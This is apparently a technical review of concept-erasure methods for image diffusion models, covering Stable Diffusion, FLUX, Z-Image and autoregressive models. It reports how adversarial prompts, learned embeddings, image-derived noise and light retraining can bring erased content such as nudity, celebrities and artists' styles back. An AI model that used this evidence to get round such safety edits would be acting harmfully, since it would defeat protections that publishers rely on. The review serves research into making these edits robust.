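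CEASE erases concepts less thoroughly than SPEED. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of erased celebrities still recognised rose from 0.3% with SPEED to 3.5% with CEASE, and for objects and characters it rose from 5.7% to 11.8%. On version 2.1, which has a different text encoder, the share for celebrities rose from 12.2% to 34.2%. A publisher who had promised 100 people that the model would no longer draw them could hardly accept that failure rate. Other celebrities didn't benefit on version 2.1 either, as recognition of them fell slightly, from 72.0% to 69.6%.

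Accumulated damage may also explain part of a finding by Saha and colleagues. They erased the 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", either all at once or one at a time, and found that erasing them one at a time removed the object more thoroughly. But their comparison covers only the target, and a model that produces only noise would also fail to draw a couch. Testing whether the models can still draw other furniture would help to settle this.

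### CARE: choosing which part of the target to remove

AdaVD subtracts along the target's value vector $t$, and CARE, the method of Upman et al., along a different direction. If the $M$ rows of a matrix $B$ are the value vectors of retained concepts, that direction is

$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t .$$

A very large $\gamma$ recovers AdaVD's direction. As $\gamma$ shrinks, $d$ loses more of what the target shares with the retained concepts. The two-dimensional example shows this effect. The target is at $(1,0)$, the only retained concept is the neighbour at $(0.8,0.6)$, and the subtraction is at full strength.

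| $\gamma$ | Length of target that remains | Distance the neighbour moves |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

In this example, protecting the neighbour more always leaves more of the target in place. CARE can do better with real value vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions, because a target can have many features that the retained concepts lack. When Upman et al. erased Snoopy, his CLIP score fell to 19.42 with CARE, compared with 20.28 with AdaVD. CARE also improved the FID for Mickey Mouse, from 5.72 to 4.43, and for the other four concepts tested.

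When Upman et al. erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Snoopy's score was about the same as before, but Mickey's fell only to 22.55, from 26.57 in the unedited model. AdaVD reduced it to 19.93. The concepts meant to survive still changed less than with AdaVD, and Upman et al. see this as a shift towards preservation. They don't report erasing Mickey on his own, so the weaker erasure may have more to do with Mickey than with the number of targets.

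The more detailed results for Snoopy are more mixed. After CARE erased only Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about half as much as when SpongeBob was himself a target. Yet SpongeBob's FID was better with CARE than with AdaVD, and his CLIP score was 27.24 when CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together. Erasing more concepts should not do less harm, so some of these figures may be wrong. The results for celebrities are more consistent. When CARE erased Bruce Lee, the FID for Marilyn Monroe improved from 6.68 to 3.29, and her CLIP score stayed the same.

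CARE also needs careful tuning. Bruce Lee was hardly erased at $\gamma=0.1$, with a CLIP score of 30.0, but the score fell to 17.2 at $\gamma=0.2$. The retained concepts must also not be too close to the target. Retaining related concepts raised his score to 22.9 and, unexpectedly, worsened the FID for Tom Cruise.

### Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring: limiting how far the target moves

A different approach is to stop pushing once the target has moved far enough. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* introduces a method, PPAA, that trains the key and value matrices until two conditions hold. With $W_0$ for an original matrix, $W$ for the edited one, $c$ for the target and $c^*$ for the anchor, these are

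$$\mathrm{sim}(Wc,W_0c)\le m_{\text{push}},\qquad \frac{\mathrm{sim}(Wc,W_0c^*)}{\mathrm{sim}(W_0c,W_0c^*)}\ge m_{\text{pull}} .$$

The push condition requires the new output to differ enough from the old one. The pull condition requires it to keep a certain share of its original similarity to the anchor. In the paper's example, the anchor "professional" has a similarity of 0.9 to "nurse" and 0.4 to "street performer". At the setting used in the experiments, $m_{\text{pull}}=0.4$, the two concepts would have to keep similarities of at least 0.36 and 0.16. A single fixed threshold would be too strict for "street performer" or too loose for "nurse". Once both conditions hold, these parts of the loss are zero and stop changing the model. Two further terms preserve the anchor's output and the model's ability to denoise without a prompt.

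The researchers tested PPAA on neighbouring concepts that were not used in its training. After erasing celebrities such as Barack Obama, they generated images of 50 other celebrities, and they did the same with artists' styles. At similar levels of erasure, PPAA changed these neighbours less than STEREO and the other methods did.

The nudity tests used everyday captions because there is no standard set of neighbouring concepts. The last column of the table gives the CMMD between images from each edited model and images from the original. CMMD measures the distance between two sets of images and serves the same purpose as FID. DUO trains the model on preferences between pairs of images.

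| Nudity | CCE success (%) | UnlearnDiff success (%) | Change in everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 79 | 92 | 4.05 |
| ESD | 69 | 92 | 13.94 |
| DUO | 1 | 47 | 6.44 |
| STEREO | 4 | 8 | 139.47 |
| PPAA | 20 | 83 | 1.43 |

STEREO changed everyday images almost a hundred times as much as PPAA by this measure. Its FID rose only slightly in the earlier comparison, probably because that comparison used real photographs as the reference. PPAA stays much closer to the original model's pictures, but UnlearnDiff brings nudity back in 83% of cases, so PPAA gives little protection to a publisher who releases the weights. DUO balances protection and preservation better than either on nudity, but it did poorly on celebrities, styles and characters.

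The researchers suggest combining PPAA with STEREO's search stage, since PPAA only replaces the erasure step. PPAA would then have many more embeddings to push away, and some of them would overlap with neighbours. It is unclear how much of PPAA's advantage would remain.

### Whether the conflict is inherent

A linear edit can delete the target and leave every retained concept unchanged if and only if the target is not a linear combination of the retained ones. In two dimensions, for example, a matrix can send the target $(1,0)$ to zero and keep a retained concept at $(0.8,0.6)$, but it also moves $(0,1)$, a concept that nobody listed, to $(1.33,1)$. If the retained concept were only 10 degrees from the target, $(0,1)$ would move to $(5.67,1)$. The harm to the unlisted concept grows as the retained concept gets closer to the target.

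Current methods don't seem to have reached that limit. In the lookalike test by Amara and colleagues, ESD and AdvUnlearn preserved neighbours about equally well, but the erased object remained recognisable in 24.5% of ESD's images and 8.7% of AdvUnlearn's. If shared features explained all the damage, two methods that preserve neighbours equally well would also erase the object equally well. ACE's results on composition suggest the same, at least for ordinary prompts.

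Nonlinear edits have more freedom than linear ones. GrOCE changes a prompt only if it contains the target, so it can spare neighbouring concepts completely, but a user can then describe the target without naming it. This is hard to prevent in a model that combines features well. For example, Snoopy is a white cartoon beagle with black ears, and a model that can still draw and combine those features has kept most of what it needs to draw him. Models edited with AdvUnlearn and SalUn lost much of this ability, which may be part of why they are hard to attack.

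## Whether the concept is gone, and whether the methods carry over to newer models

If an edited model draws an ordinary dog when asked for Snoopy, it may have lost the ability to draw him, or only the link between his name and his picture. The dog looks the same either way. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. A coherent picture of something else is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost anything. The difference matters most to a publisher who releases the weights, because people who have them can steer the model in ways other than text.

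### Two accounts of what an edit does

Lu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describe two ways in which an edit could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the image and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In destruction-based removal, it makes images of the target unlikely whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

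$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x).$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the model produces image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c\mid x)$ is how strongly it associates that image with the prompt $c$. Avoidance changes the factor $P(c\mid x)$, while destruction lowers $P(x)$ for every image that shows the target.

The group edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, erasing ten objects and three artists' styles. Two of the methods, RECE and STEREO, are erasure loops. The crudest of the seven is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update to make the target less likely.

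Of the four kinds of probe, the first searches for an input that revives the target. The second gives the edited model visual context, such as a picture with a part missing or one that the original model started but did not finish. The third disturbs the generation process with noise, and the fourth tracks what the model draws instead of the target as the edit gets stronger. The table, from the May 2025 preprint, shows how often a classifier recognised the target, in percent. The last column gives the same measure for concepts that the edit should have left intact.

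| Method | Name in prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiff | Unfinished picture | Noise probe | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
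| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

RECE behaves much like UCE, the edit it repeats. Its extra rounds stop most of UnlearnDiff's prompts, but textual inversion still recovers the target in 58.2% of images, so RECE mostly makes the model avoid the concept rather than removing it. STEREO looks more like removal, although the model edited with it still completed 21.2% of the unfinished pictures. When the original model had generated less of each picture, the STEREO model completed only 3.2%, while the RECE model still completed 36.5%. Lu and colleagues concede that some methods don't fit neatly into either category, avoidance or removal.

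Gradient ascent preserved other concepts as well as STEREO did and resisted textual inversion better, even though it involves no search for residual embeddings. The three methods that resisted the searches best also did the most damage outside the erased concept.

No single probe found everything. Textual inversion searches a larger space than UnlearnDiff but recovered less from the gradient-ascent models. The noise probe sometimes brought back churches after both searches had failed, which is another reason not to treat a failed search as proof that the concept is gone. However, the noise probe keeps the best of several attempts, so its figures aren't comparable with the first column.

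The test in which models fill in missing parts of a picture is harder to interpret, because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the visible part of the real object. It recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the pictures completed by edited models, compared with 78% for the unedited model. CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone range from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model. Task vectors scored 25.9 and could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*, although they resist textual inversion about as well as STEREO does.

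The tracking probe's results fit the two accounts, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. As ESD's edit got stronger, its images became varied and resembled images generated without a prompt, whereas gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on a single replacement. ESD's training target starts from the prediction without a prompt, so its result would be expected regardless of how much of the concept remains in the model.

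None of this evidence includes a control, a model that never learned the target concept. A good image model might be able to finish a half-drawn church even if its training data contained no churches. Stable Diffusion 2.0 could serve as a rough control for nudity, since its makers removed explicit images from its training data.

### Whether further training brings the concept back

*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, May 2025) tested whether light retraining restores erased objects. One retraining method reverses ESD's objective. The other is DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The table gives average recognition rates, in percent, for ten object classes, nine of which Lu and colleagues also used.

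| Edited with | Before the edit | After the edit | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept without removing it. The table is bad news for a publisher whether or not the concept was dormant, but it doesn't quite establish that it was. Both kinds of training show the model the concept again, so the model may be learning it as well as recovering it. Two results from applying UCE and then DreamBooth don't look like the recovery of a dormant ability. Recognisable chain saws appeared in 98.5% of images, more than the 77.3% before any edit. Golf balls appeared in 68.5% of images after UCE, but in only 15% after DreamBooth.

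The researchers also report that retraining took less than seven minutes. They timed it on cassette players, which even the unedited model drew recognisably in only 6.8% of images, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a well-learned concept returns. A better test would give the same training to a model that was never trained on the target and compare the speed.

Neither ESD nor UCE is an erasure loop, but a later retraining test included one, AdvUnlearn. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, a November 2026 paper, reports the test and introduces its own method, CeFlune, which edits a few layers. After the erased models were briefly retrained on pictures in Van Gogh's style, a classifier again found the style in 82% to 98.5% of images from ESD, UCE and two other methods. The share rose from 1% to 100% with CeFlune, but only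 from 8% to 27.5% with AdvUnlearn.

AdvUnlearn's result may have more to do with where in the model the retraining took place. The researchers retrained only parts added to the U-Net, whereas AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder. CeFlune's result shows more clearly that resistance to attacks doesn't imply resistance to retraining, because CeFlune resisted attacks better on average than any other method in the paper.

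### Inputs other than text

People also use image models to edit pictures and to make new pictures of a particular subject. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4: text, learned embeddings, and starting noise calculated from an existing picture. The targets were ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and dogs. Receler was the only erasure loop in the comparison. The table shows the percentage of images in which an object detector found the target, for inputs made with and without access to the edited model's weights.

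| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, no access | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, with access | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise from a picture, no access | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise from a picture, with access | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler's adversarial training works well against text prompts and embeddings learned on the original model, but it gives almost no protection when generation starts from noise derived from a picture of the target. That noise carries information about the picture, so a model might be able to rebuild an airplane it knows nothing about, and the missing control matters here too. Anyone using this method already has a picture of the target, so the practical risk lies mainly in altering pictures. This is a real concern when the target is nudity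 and the picture shows an actual person.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE, which uses attention maps partway through generation to find where the target is forming and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the hardest test, it cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. But that test assumes the user has the weights, and such a user could leave IRECE out.

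The CeFlune paper tested four more loops on nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. UnlearnDiff attacks through the prompt, while RECALL and IVO, the paper's own attack, use images or the starting noise. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | RECALL | IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 58.1 | 85.6 | 94.2 |
| RECE | 55.9 | 66.5 | 61.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 25.7 | 62.1 | 57.5 |
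| STEREO | 24.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| AEGIS | 72.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| CeFlune | 26.6 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO resisted prompt attacks best in the BARRIER comparison, but they do much worse against attacks that target something other than the text. IVO's figures are somewhat inflated because it counts an attack as successful if any of 30 candidate images shows the target. AEGIS does far worse in IVO's tests than in its own paper. The AEGIS model tested there produced nudity in 42.5% of images even without an attack, so it may not be a faithful reproduction.

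More training makes failures harder to find. In the July 2026 study *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, the share of test ideas that exposed a failure fell from 69% to 39% as ESD training increased from 100 to 500 epochs.

### Larger and newer diffusion models

Most of the evidence on erasure comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The CeFlune paper lists the models that 22 earlier methods support, based on those methods' papers and published code. It lists RECE and AEGIS as supporting models up to Stable Diffusion 2, and AdvUnlearn and STEREO as supporting only version 1.

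Meng and colleagues tested Dark Miner on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from 2023, where it reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 24.7% to 6.9%. This 72% reduction is close to the 75% they achieved on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion XL still uses a U-Net conditioned on text through cross-attention, so every step of the erasure loop works as before.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX change more. They replace the U-Net with a transformer and use flow matching. In flow matching, a half-finished image is a straight-line mixture of picture and noise, and the network predicts the velocity $v$ along that line. The suppression step adapts easily because ESD's loss also works with velocities instead of noise predictions. Textual inversion can also carry over, since it only needs gradients. Checking the finished images doesn't depend on the architecture.

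RECE's search is harder to transfer. Its formula assumes that one fixed text embedding enters every edited matrix. In these transformers, text and image influence each other in the attention layers, so the representation of the text changes as it passes through the network. CeFlune adapted UCE, on which RECE depends, to Stable Diffusion 3, but the edit had almost no effect. The target was absent from 31.4% of images before the edit and 35.1% after it. A better adaptation might be more effective.

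EraseAnything (2025) was designed for FLUX. According to *FlowErase-RL* and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), it trains LoRA adapters by alternating between two stages. One applies ESD's loss and reduces attention to the target's words, and the other protects unrelated concepts. EraseAnything doesn't search for residual embeddings, so it isn't an erasure loop.

Results on Stable Diffusion 3 were uneven, and the ranking of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was evidently a poor guide to their ranking on the newer model. On average, the target was absent from 61.5% of EraseAnything's images and from 62.6% of those from its successor, *EraseAnything++* (2026). EraseAnything removed Van Gogh's style from 98% of images but garbage trucks from only 25%. ESD averaged 95.8%, but its CLIP score fell from 25.4 to 14.5 when the target was Van Gogh. SalUn, which badly damaged Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several earlier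 tests, erased 92.8% with no loss in CLIP score.

### When text and image share the same weights

FLUX keeps separate matrices for text and image in at least part of the network. Z-Image, a newer model with 6 billion parameters, puts both into one sequence and processes them with the same matrices. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning with ESD or EraseAnything made Z-Image produce noise, because any change meant for the text also changed how the model handles the image.

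Their remedy is to apply the edit only to text tokens. If $H$ holds all the tokens, $W$ is an original matrix and $\Delta W$ is the learned change, the layer computes

$$HW+S\,H\,\Delta W,$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for text tokens and zeros for image tokens. With this restriction, older methods run on Z-Image without collapsing. It also means that the edit can't simply disappear into the shared matrix $W$, since the model has to keep treating the two kinds of token differently. A user with the weights could presumably leave the change out.

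Z-Erase also limits damage during training. Let $L_t$ be the preservation loss after step $t$, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance. The weight $\lambda$ on preservation then follows

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\beta\left[\frac{L_{t-1}-L_t}{\alpha}+\varepsilon\right].$$

If a step raises the preservation loss by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, the bracket is negative and preservation gets more weight. Otherwise preservation gets less weight and the erasure becomes more aggressive. The rule is like the damage limit for stopping a loop, but it applies at every step. The total damage it allows still grows with the number of steps, and it measures damage only on an empty prompt and the retained prompts.

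On the I2P prompts, Z-Erase reduced NudeNet's detections from 649 to 161 and hardly changed FID (26.3 to 26.5). UCE reduced them to 157, but its FID rose to 38.4. Without an attack, the edited model showed nudity in 10.5% of cases. When Jiang and colleagues attacked it, this rose to 24.9% under Ring-A-Bell and 42.8% under an attack designed for flow models. Erasure was weaker for objects, whose score fell only from 24.7 to 23.1. The paper calls this score an accuracy, but it looks like a CLIP score, and the drop is small either way.

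### Autoregressive image models

An autoregressive model draws a picture as a sequence of visual tokens, each chosen in light of the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(x_k\mid x_{<k},c).$$

Models that generate images as tokens don't predict noise, so both the search and the suppression step need new losses. A search like Dark Miner's would have to look for an embedding that makes the tokens of the example pictures likely.

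*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, June 2026) supplied a suppression step. A frozen copy of the model generates an image of the concept to be erased. At each position in that image, the method computes next-token scores with the concept's prompt and with an empty prompt, then combines them into a training target using ESD's formula. The model being trained learns to match the resulting probabilities at every position. Both sets of scores must be conditioned on the same earlier tokens. When the researchers used two separately generated images instead, the model's images became incoherent before the Coca-Cola logo disappeared. Matching the whole distribution also harmed image quality less than training on one preferred token, with an FID of 15.4 against 23.2.

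The next table shows how often detectors found the target in images from three models, in percent, before and after the edit.

| Target and test | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, I2P prompts | 17.8 → 5.3 | 7.7 → 1.2 | 14.4 → 5.2 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell prompts | 91.6 → 3.2 | 82.1 → 11.6 | 55.8 → 1.1 |
| Gore | 87.7 → 39.1 | 86.9 → 56.8 | 94.7 → 77.8 |
| Coca-Cola | 94.6 → 5.2 | 98.7 → 4.1 | 87.8 → 0.2 |

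A logo is easy to erase and gore is hard, perhaps because a logo always looks much the same. A longer description of the target worked better than a short one for nudity on all three models, but worse for the Coca-Cola logo on Emu3-Gen. The logo remained in 91.2% of that model's images when the target prompt described the lettering in detail, compared with 4.1% when it was just "Coca-Cola logo".

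The method has trouble erasing several targets at once. On Janus-Pro, merging the edits for two object classes erased both completely, but with five classes the targets survived in 47.6% of images. The Ring-A-Bell results come from a fixed benchmark, and Shakibania and colleagues leave to future work attacks that adapt to the edited model. A figure of 3.2% on that benchmark is therefore much weaker evidence of erasure than the same figure under an adaptive attack would be.

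### CeFlune: finding where to edit

For new architectures, CeFlune searches for the parts of the network that respond to the concept, rather than assuming that the concept lies in the cross-attention layers. The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare a person's brain activity during a task with activity at rest. Here the "task" is a prompt that names the target, and "rest" is an empty prompt.

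The units are linear modules, each with a weight matrix and usually a bias. For each one, CeFlune measures how widely activity spreads across the output's elements, subtracts the same measure for the input, and records the difference throughout generation. It averages these records over 60 random starts. CeFlune selects a module for editing if its record with the target's prompt does not correlate significantly with its record at rest. It then trains the selected modules with a loss based on ESD's, plus terms that limit other changes and pull the modules' responses back towards rest.

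Every transformer and U-Net contains linear modules, so the same procedure runs on all of them. After CeFlune's edits, the target was absent from 96.8% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, averaged over six concepts, and from 93.2% on FLUX. The rate was only 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on XL, although both use a U-Net, as version 1.4 does.

The choice of modules matters. For parachutes on version 1.4, CeFlune edits six of 264 modules. Editing the same number of randomly chosen modules for each concept instead lowered the average erasure rate from 96.8% to 67.1% and raised IVO's success rate from 43.5% to 88.6%. But the selection is sensitive to chance. With 20 random starts instead of 60, the overlap with the final selection was 45%.

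Preservation of other content is less convincing than the averages suggest. The parachute edit lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 25.8 to 19.6. After the Van Gogh edit, the score for other artists' styles fell from 31.5 to 24.9, compared with 29.9 for AdvUnlearn. The paper still describes these styles as largely intact.

CeFlune doesn't search for residual embeddings, but it could serve as the suppression step in a loop that does. The parachute edit took 36 minutes, so five rounds would take about three hours, plus the time for the searches. Each round would change how the modules respond, so the loop might have to locate the concept again before every edit.
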